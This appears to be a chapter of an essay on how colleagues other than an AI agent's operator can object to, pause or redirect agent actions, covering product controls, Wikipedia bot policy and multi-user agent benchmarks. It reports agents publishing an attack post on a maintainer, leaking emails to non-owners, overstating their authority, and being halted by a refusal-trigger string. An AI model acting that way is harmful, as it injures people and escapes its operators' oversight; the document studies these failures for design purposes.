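Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected people may need only four things: the action that involves them, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. For Priya, one line would be enough: "Retry job off at 17:00. Dana approved this. To stop it, message her." This works only if the line is true and Dana can be reached. Making the agent's entire log public wouldn't solve the problem, and it could expose private information or become a way to monitor staff.

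### Five designs for the same thread

The next table applies the four conditions to Priya's reply, assuming that the agent's post doesn't name its operator and that Priya replies in the thread without naming the agent.

| Design | Can Priya tell who runs it and whether it is reading? | Does her message arrive? | Can it change the action in time? | Can she see what became of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
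| Post and end the session | No | No | No | No |
| Forward replies to the operator | Not until Dana answers | Yes, to Dana | If Dana reads it before 17:00 | If Dana answers in the thread |
| Mention-only | No | No | No | No |
| Follow its own thread | Once it answers, she knows it is reading but not who runs it | Yes, to the agent | If the agent can cancel the task or alert Dana | If the agent answers |
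| Read the whole channel | Once it answers, she knows it is reading but not who runs it | Yes, to the agent | If the agent can cancel the task or alert Dana | If the agent answers where she will look |

To compare the costs, suppose that people write 200 more messages in the channel that day. Five of them are replies in the agent's thread, and none names the agent. Suppose also that each message the agent receives starts one model run.

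| Design | Extra model runs (money) | Noise | What else the agent takes in (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and end the session | 0 | None | Nothing |
| Forward replies to the operator | 0 | Five notices to Dana | Nothing |
| Mention-only | 0 | None | Nothing until somebody names it |
| Follow its own thread | 5 | Up to five answers in one thread | The five replies |
| Read the whole channel | 200 | Possible answers anywhere in the channel | Everything people write there |

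For this message, mention-only is no better than ending the session. It would have worked if Priya had typed the agent's name, but nobody had told her she needed to.

An ordinary program can forward each reply to Dana without a language model, but this relies on her noticing the replies that matter. If she ran ten such agents, she would get 50 notices a day, and a warning about refunds would sit in the same list as several messages that just say "thanks". Forwarding replies to a second person too would help when she is on holiday, but each of them might assume that the other is dealing with the replies.

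An agent that follows its own thread can answer Priya directly, and five model runs are unlikely to cost much. This design suits an agent that announces plans, because most people will object right under the announcement. But the agent would miss the message about the payment provider that the engineer posted elsewhere in the channel at 14:00.

An agent that reads the whole channel would receive that message, but it would need forty times as many model runs. It would still have to connect the message with the retry job and decide to act on it. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag usually does nothing about a channel message that doesn't mention it. It starts an investigation on its own only if somebody in the channel has told it to pick up that kind of work. It also tracks whether people act on its unprompted replies, and replies less in channels where people ignore them. This reduces noise,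 but a team that has ignored a month of trivial offers might also get fewer useful ones.

The outcome can also be hard to find. When Claude passes a message to work already under way in another thread, it reports any resulting change in that thread, where Priya may not look. Claude can also offer help on a card that only one person can see. If it offered this way to look into the refunds for Priya, Tom wouldn't know about the offer unless she accepted it.

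Priya can't learn who runs the agent from any of the five designs, though the post could easily include Dana's name. For this shutdown, the best choice is probably an agent that follows its own thread, names Dana in the post, alerts her to any objection it can't settle, and has the 17:00 task check for open objections before running.

### What colleagues can switch off

Some products give colleagues direct control over an agent that somebody else set up. Most of these controls affect what the agent reads or posts. The table shows how each control would have affected the 17:00 shutdown, which a separate scheduler carries out.

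| Control | What it does | Would it have prevented the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Claude Tag to respond only when mentioned in a thread | Claude stops following that thread | No |
| Typing "!mute", or pressing thumbs-down under a reply | Claude goes silent in that thread | No |
| Setting a channel to mention-only | Claude sends no unprompted replies to new messages there | No |
| Removing Claude from a channel | Claude can no longer read or post there | No |
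| Pressing the Stop button in a thread | Interrupts work in progress | Only if the agent was still working |
| Steering Grok Build from a thread | Gives a running agent new information or instructions | Only if the agent was still running and could cancel the task |

The thumbs-down button could make things worse. Someone who disagrees with a plan might well press it, and Claude would then go silent in the thread where people are objecting. An "@Claude" mention with a request turns Claude back on, but a person who only wanted to register disagreement may not realise that they turned anything off. In other agents, the same button may do nothing. Slack recommends that developers offer feedback buttons, but the developers have to write the code that determines what a press does.

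Removing the agent from the channel has a similar drawback. If Priya had done so at 10:45, the agent could no longer have received objections or posted a correction there, and the scheduler would still have switched off the job at 17:00.

A stop button is closer to what Priya needs, but Slack shows one only while an agent's status is "processing", and only if the developer has subscribed to the event that reports a press. A session with that status times out after an hour unless the developer's program renews it. Dana's agent had finished by 10:01, so a stop button would have had nothing to interrupt at 10:40. To help Priya, the button would have to cancel the scheduled task.

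Any member of a channel can also ask Claude Tag to remember which kinds of untagged messages to answer, and it then applies the instruction to everyone's messages there. Somebody on the payments team could have told it to answer any message about refunds. This seems more useful than a mute command, but it only works if somebody thinks of it before the problem arises.

Administrators can take some of these powers away. They can lock Claude's participation setting for one channel or the company's entire Slack, and Claude then declines members' requests to change it. They can also restrict the command that removes Claude. These restrictions can stop one annoyed person from silencing an agent that the whole team relies on, but a colleague may not find out about the lock until they try to change the setting.

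The coding tool Grok Build, formerly called Cursor, goes further by letting colleagues redirect the agent while it works. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, published on 7 December 2026, describes how people can mention "@Build" in Slack, Teams and several other services, after which teammates can add context or steer the agent. If the agent needs permission, it asks the right person and tells the channel what it is waiting for. Such a message would have let Priya see that the work had paused and why.

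The agent works with the access rights of whoever is steering it. It also credits code to that person, sends them approval requests privately and bills them for the usage. If Priya steered Dana's agent, she would in effect become its operator for a while. Because the agent would have only her access rights, she couldn't use it to do anything she couldn't do herself. This arrangement also makes clear who is responsible, although that person can change during a thread.

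But Priya might not be able to steer it. Cursor allows this only for people on the same Cursor team who have their own access to the code repository, and only if the "Team Followups" setting permits it. Someone who handles refunds may not need access to the retry job's code. The rule is sensible for changes to the code, but Priya only needed to report a fact, and it would have been safe to let her do that without any access.

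### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have long worked alongside bots that other people run. The English-language site's bot policy gives them much of what Priya lacked.

Before a bot may make edits, its operator must get approval for each task. The operator describes precisely what the bot will do, other editors can comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually allows a short supervised trial first. The account must be recognisable as a bot's and prominently identify the operator's account. The operator must also repair any damage the bot does.

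Wikipedia requires bot operators to answer questions "cordially, promptly, and appropriately", or to make sure that somebody else does. They have to answer on Wikipedia itself, so a person with a complaint needn't open an account elsewhere. Operators aren't supposed to reply through the bot's account, but they can redirect its discussion page to their own, so on Wikipedia Priya's message could have gone straight to Dana's page.

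Editors have several ways to halt a bot that causes serious trouble. Many bots have a stop button on their page, which anyone with a complaint should try first. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, editors can ask an administrator to block the account. The policy also suggests that a bot can check a particular page and act on the value it finds there, so that people other than the operator can switch it off. A pinned message whose status Priya could change to "on hold" would work the same way.

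The policy works well for identifying a bot's operator and delivering complaints, but less well on timing, because editors usually see an edit only after the bot has made it. Most bots should therefore work slowly enough for people to review their edits, usually at no more than 20 a minute. Reviewing edits afterwards is reasonable for an encyclopaedia, where anyone can restore the previous version of a page, but would be much less reasonable for payments.

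The operator's duties would suit language-model agents with hardly any change. The approval system fits less well because it assumes that someone can describe the task in advance, and an agent told to "find bugs and fix them" keeps choosing new tasks. The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. Read strictly, this would rule out most of what people want language-model agents to do.

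In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create Wikipedia articles without approval as a bot, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. It worked at about the pace of a human editor, so its speed didn't reveal that it was a bot, but volunteers who check new articles recognised AI-written text. When they raised this with the account, it replied that it was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude.

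A stop control is more reliable when it works without the cooperation of the agent or its operator. On Wikipedia, an editor posted a string designed to make Claude refuse to continue, and the agent's account stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. When the blocking editor later asked about the account's purpose, it answered on its discussion page, where blocked users can normally still write. Somebody tried the string again, but it failed. The editor who had first used it found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime. The block on editing articles still held because Wikipedia's software enforced it.

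The account also named a person as its operator, though no one had asked for the name. Editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. The bot policy avoids this problem by requiring a link to the operator's Wikipedia account, not a legal name. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a blog post published under the agent's name, describes the block as fair and says that editors then hardly mentioned the edits and mostly asked who was running the agent. Some editors doubted that it was really an agent, but they would also have needed to know who was running the account if it was a person pretending to be one.

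Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI-written text, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, but a person has to review the suggestions first.

Other volunteer projects have shorter rules with much the same purpose. At Fedora, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, every bot account needs a page with contact details for the people who run it. Anyone can ask a named team to disable a bot that causes immediate problems (mattdm, *please document bot account policy*). On the chat network Libera.Chat, a bot needs permission from a channel's moderators before it may join. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept bringing in language-model agents anyway, and that several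 had sent emails suggesting they thought the rule didn't cover their software. Extending an old rule to agents may be easy, but the people who run them also have to know that it applies.

### An operator nobody could find

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project required that a human who understood the code be involved in every contribution, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal as a matter of routine. He couldn't identify the agent's operator.

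The agent's account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was running on OpenClaw, which is freely available software, and that no central company could shut it down. He also couldn't find out whose computer it was on. He published an appeal to whoever had deployed the agent, offered to let them contact him anonymously, and asked anyone unsure whether it was theirs to check. The agent apologised in the thread and in another post, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

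In a follow-up, Shambaugh showed that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack about eight hours in. Nobody had yet come forward, and he complained that people had "no feedback mechanism" for correcting such an agent.

The operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh, still anonymously. According to the account Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to set regular reminders to check for mentions and respond to them. When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reactions to its post attacking Shambaugh, they told it only that it "should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

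Unlike Dana's agent, which never received Priya's objection, this one received many messages and answered them, but no person would take responsibility. The operator had arranged for the agent to handle complaints about itself. Wikipedia prevents this by banning replies through a bot's account. Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code in his own project, but he had no power over a blog post elsewhere, and the post stayed up even after the apology.

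The evidence comes from Shambaugh, the target of the attack, and from an anonymous operator whose story nobody can check. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Whichever is true, he couldn't find the person responsible when he needed to.

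He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon went quiet. He now wants rules that require AI agents to identify themselves and be traceable to their operators, and that require platforms to enforce this. That would be difficult on the open internet and would make it harder for people to stay anonymous. Tracing an agent is much easier inside a company, because somebody usually has to authorise it before it can join the company's Slack. At Dana's company, an administrator could probably have told Priya within minutes who ran the agent, if she had known to ask.

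## Whose objections should bind the agent

Suppose the agent had been following its own thread, so that Priya's message reached it at 10:40. It would then have needed a rule for objections from people who aren't its operator. It could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the agent does | In Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hear | Takes the objection into account when it next decides about the action | It considers that switching off the job will also stop refunds |
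| Answer | Replies where the objector will see it, with a decision and a reason | It explains that another program also issues those refunds |
| Pause | Holds the action until someone entitled to decide has done so | It leaves the job running and asks Dana |
| Obey | Does what the objector asks | Priya tells it to repair the job instead, and it does |

An objection binds the agent if the agent must pause or obey even when it finds the objection unconvincing. The agent can read and answer an objection without giving the objector control over the decision, so there is little reason for it to do this only for its operator.

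Priya reported a fact rather than giving an order. In Wei and colleagues' account, only certain people may cancel an agent's promise, but anyone may supply evidence, which the agent should check before it drops the promise. They tested whether agents check such evidence, using claims such as that a meeting room was closed on the day of the booking. When the agents had no rule about who may cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the claim in 65 percent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 56 percent. The other four models checked in at most 35 percent. An agent that looked into what else the retry job does might have called off the shutdown even if Priya had no authority over it, but she couldn't have counted on that.

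### The case for obeying only the operator

The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody has to answer for what the agent does, and people can fairly answer only for what they control.
2. An agent can't reliably tell an honest colleague from a manipulative one.
3. A colleague with a good objection can take it to the operator.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that agents should leave authority over agreements, commitments and priorities with their user, and refer anything beyond their mandate to that user. Otherwise, a chain of small requests could gradually turn an agent's work towards purposes nobody authorised.

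There is a good deal of evidence for the second premise. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues found that agents complied with most requests from people who didn't own them to run commands, move files and hand over emails. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. The agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. One agent declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but still gave away the owner's private email address. Like the study's other cases, this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

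Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured a milder version of the problem on 16 models. They took office and household tasks in a simulated set of apps and added one message from somebody who hadn't set the task. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a contact writes that a different one would be better. On average, this one message made the models fail 42.2 percent of the tasks they otherwise passed. Instructions planted in a record, which security researchers have studied much more, made them fail 9.7 percent.

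Strong models were not safer. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell from 92.5 to 32.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 90.8 to 66.7 percent. In a version that combined this message with three other hazards, agents that had read the message followed it 46.2 percent of the time. The rate was similar whoever had sent it, and whether following it moved money or credentials or made a reversible change.

Every added message in this test was one the agent should have ignored, so the test measures whether agents obey too easily, not whether they can recognise a good objection. An agent that disregarded all colleagues would get a perfect score on this hazard, but it would also switch off the refunds.

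Published guidelines for models also put the user above outsiders, though they don't settle Priya's position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer who built the product, then the user, then default guidelines. The outputs of tools and quoted text have "No Authority". Messages can come from a user, but there is no separate category for the user's colleagues, so a great deal depends on how the developer passes Priya's words to the model:

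- If they arrive as a user message, as Dana's do, they have the same authority as Dana's. A later instruction then replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so Priya could cancel Dana's plan just by writing after her.
- If the agent fetches the thread with a tool, Priya's words have no authority as instructions. The agent can presumably still use the fact they contain.

A higher-level instruction can give authority to text that otherwise has none. If Dana told the agent to cancel the shutdown if anyone in the thread reports a problem, Priya's objection would bind it. These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI updates them regularly. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent that fills in details by itself to control its real-world side effects carefully. That would be a reason to delay the shutdown regardless of who mentioned the refunds.

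The first of the three premises supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. If Priya could redirect the agent and it then broke something, it would be unclear whether she or Dana was responsible. A pause doesn't blur responsibility in the same way. Wikipedia's administrators can block a bot, and its operator still has to repair the damage it did. Colleagues also can't rely on the agent to tell them what its operator authorised. Borges and Gill found that Liv, the agent in the group chats, once described its actions in a way that implied more freedom than Borges had given it.

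The evidence for the second premise has a similar limit, because the outsiders in both studies wanted the agents to do something, such as hand over emails or change a payment. Even if an agent is too willing to act on strangers' requests, it might still be safe for it to stop when a stranger asks.

The third premise is simply false in the running example, because the post didn't name Dana.

### The case for giving colleagues some power

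The opposing argument starts from the people affected. If refunds stop, Priya's team has to handle the complaints, while Dana may not notice until the next morning. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend that authority over a shared assistant come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent. They also say users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions, and warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

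Being affected by a decision is too broad a test by itself. A change to a company's expenses system affects everybody who travels, and if each of them could block it, nobody could ever change the system. Some good decisions also deliberately take something away from a person, such as access to files they no longer need.

The agent should hear Priya because she knows about the refunds, and that knowledge can improve the decision even though it does not give her the right to make it. Her knowledge justifies a binding pause only because agents so often fail to check what they are told.

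A better reason is that the operator may be away. Under an operator-only rule, if Dana is away at 17:00, the shutdown goes ahead even though nobody has considered the objection and rejected it. Dana could name a deputy, but the agent would still need a default for when the deputy is away too.

The agent's own post also gives Priya a claim. On Wei and colleagues' account, only the person to whom the agent owes a promise, or someone named by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it. A manager can't cancel a promise just by being senior. Dana set the shutdown task, so on this account Priya can't cancel it. But she can insist on the second promise in the post, to leave the job running if somebody reported a problem, because the agent owes that one to her among others. She would have no such claim if the post had said only "I'm switching the job off at 17:00", so a general rule is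 still necessary.

### An objection that won too much and then nothing

In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no such rule, Ash, published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected in the public channel. The complaint was fair, and Ash apologised and offered to remove that researcher's name or the whole list.

The researcher wasn't satisfied, and Ash conceded more. It deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its stored memory. It offered to delete the entire memory file, then refused, calling that demand disproportionate. It agreed to leave the server. It also declined to respond to people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It announced a dozen or more times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

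After more than an hour of this, Ash's owner wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash could remove anybody who wanted it gone. Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay."

A colleague with a real grievance got far more than it justified, and other people lost the use of the agent for a while. That supports limiting what colleagues can demand. But the owner then undid the largest concession with a single message, without having to explain why the objection was wrong. The owner was probably right to keep Ash on the server. However, the same message would also have undone a reasonable concession, such as an agreement never to name people without asking.

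Even the deletion was incomplete. The names were gone from Ash's files but remained in its running session, and a second researcher noticed that Ash could still identify the person who had complained. An agent's agreement does little to protect a colleague unless something outside the conversation enforces it.

### What agents do when users conflict

Researchers have begun to test agents that take instructions from several people at once. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in three kinds of situation. In the one closest to a dispute over a plan, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give instructions in the same conversation. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to choose which instructions to follow, giving priority to users with higher authority, and carry them out exactly, including details such as a word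 limit.

| Model | Carried out correctly when users agreed | Carried out correctly when users conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Conflict may not explain the whole drop, because the two columns come from different tasks. The researchers gave four older models the conflict tasks with only one user's request at a time. Two models improved, by 5.8 and 11.0 points, one didn't change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

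The result was clearer for scheduling, where the same four models arranged meetings either with every participant or with one organiser who knew everyone's constraints. Their success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher with a single organiser. This is a practical argument for having one operator, separate from the question of who deserves a say.

Yang and colleagues tested a shortcut on two models, removing messages from people without authority before the model received them. GPT-4o mini's score rose 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell 5.2, a drop small enough to be chance. They warn that such filtering can remove context the model needs. If Priya's message were filtered out, the agent would follow Dana's instructions and never learn about the refunds.

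More people in the conversation can also make an agent safer. In a test where an outsider tried to get protected information, GPT-5.2 leaked some of it in 32 percent of conversations when it was alone with the outsider, and in none when authorised users were also taking part. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, protected information better when it was alone with the outsider.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves the decision about authority from the model to ordinary software. The software looks up what each user may see and whose instructions come first, runs the model separately for each user, and checks the output before anyone receives it. On Yang and colleagues' test, with four models, this improved instruction-following by up to 48.9 points and kept protected information private in all the attacks. But the software enforces whatever ranking somebody has given it. If Dana ranks above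 Priya, it would carry out Dana's mistaken plan more reliably than an unaided model would.

### Anyone may pause, only some may redirect

A middle position lets any colleague put a planned action on hold by objecting to it. Only the operator, or someone the operator has named, may lift the hold, change the plan or give the agent a different task.

The difference exists because a mistaken pause usually wastes some time, while a mistaken instruction can do almost any kind of harm. A manipulator also gains much less from a pause. Under this rule, nobody could have used an objection to obtain those 124 emails. Some teams already accept a limited version of the idea. Qadri and colleagues describe how members of teams using Google's Team Agent could add "#NoAgent" to a message to keep the agent from reading it.

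None of the experiments above tests a right to pause, but two of them suggest that models wouldn't respect one without help. Lia and Dipta found that few agents stopped and said they couldn't finish when someone else's message contradicted the user. Wei and colleagues looked at cases where the person to whom the agent had promised something cancelled it, and then a bystander with no authority told the agent to go ahead.

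| Model | Acted on the bystander's word, with no rule | With a rule on who may cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 11% |
| gpt-6-luna | 72% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 0% |

If Priya's pause existed only as a message in the conversation, Tom could get most of these models to resume by writing "I think it's fine, carry on". The hold therefore belongs in the scheduler, or in a record the scheduler reads, where a program can check who is lifting it.

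In the running example, the rule works well. Priya's objection puts the shutdown on hold at 10:40, but the shutdown isn't due until 17:00, so Dana has six hours and twenty minutes to find out about the refunds and choose another plan before the hold delays anything. If she hasn't decided by 17:00, both the refunds and the double charges continue. Somebody still has to recognise that a remark about refunds is an objection, since Priya never wrote "stop".

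The rule would have helped less with Ash. The researcher could have paused any further posts, and couldn't have made Ash wipe its memory or leave. But a pause would not have removed the post that was already public. To get existing harm corrected, the objector needs the agent to act. The rule could make an exception and let people require small corrections in matters that are clearly their own, such as the removal of their name.

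#### A colleague who pauses everything

Suppose the company's agents announce 20 plans a day and one employee objects to all of them. If an operator needs five minutes to settle each objection, that employee takes up 100 minutes of other people's time a day by writing a few words about each plan.

Limiting how many pauses each person can request would stop this, but it would also penalise whoever is best at finding faults. If Priya maintains the refund system, she may have good reason to object more often than anyone else. It seems better to require a reason for each pause, look at how many of a person's objections turned out to be right, and allow only one pause per plan unless new facts emerge, so that repeating a demand for an hour's pause gains the objector nothing.

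When a pause reaches its time limit, the question should go to a second person. If the pause simply lapsed after two hours, Dana could defeat any objection by not answering it, and the objector would be in the same position Priya was in at the start.

#### An urgent repair

The case for pausing depends on waiting being fairly safe. Suppose instead that a faulty program is double-charging 30 customers a minute, and an agent is about to switch it off when a colleague who has misread the plan objects. If a person takes 40 minutes to lift the pause, 1,200 more customers are double-charged. Someone who wanted a security hole to stay open could also do real damage just by triggering a pause.

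For urgent repairs, the objection should reach a person on duty within minutes, and the agent should go ahead if nobody responds. The operator has to decide beforehand which actions count as urgent. If the agent could decide this itself, it could get around any objection by calling its plan urgent.

There may also be a safer holding state than leaving everything as it is. The agent could stop new charges but let refunds through while people argue. Some work, such as moving records between databases, is dangerous to interrupt halfway. A colleague should be able to pause the agent only before such work starts or at points the operator has marked as safe.

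#### Two colleagues who disagree

Suppose Priya objects to the shutdown, and Tom replies that customers are furious about the double charges and the job must be shut down at 17:00. Under the pause rule, Priya's hold stands because Tom can't lift it, even if thirty colleagues agree with him. The rule favours whoever wants things left as they are, which here means more double charges.

Without a rule on who may cancel a promise, models tend to settle such disputes on other grounds. In Wei and colleagues' runs without such a rule, Qwen3.8-27B dropped a promise 89 percent of the time after a peer directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 83 percent of the time. Forgetting or confusion explains part of this, since the models also dropped 31 and 17 percent, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled. Seniority also had an effect. When someone only hinted that the promised action was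 no longer necessary, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 86 percent of runs if the hint came from a manager and in 22 percent if it came from a peer.

One paragraph about who may cancel changed this a good deal. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol consulted the person it had made the promise to in 98 percent of the runs where someone without authority tried to cancel. An agent that did the same here would take Priya's and Tom's arguments to Dana and let her choose.

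Pausing gives Dana time, but it can't settle a dispute in which one colleague objects to acting and the other objects to waiting. If she is on a plane at 17:00, the outcome depends on whether she had already named someone else to decide.
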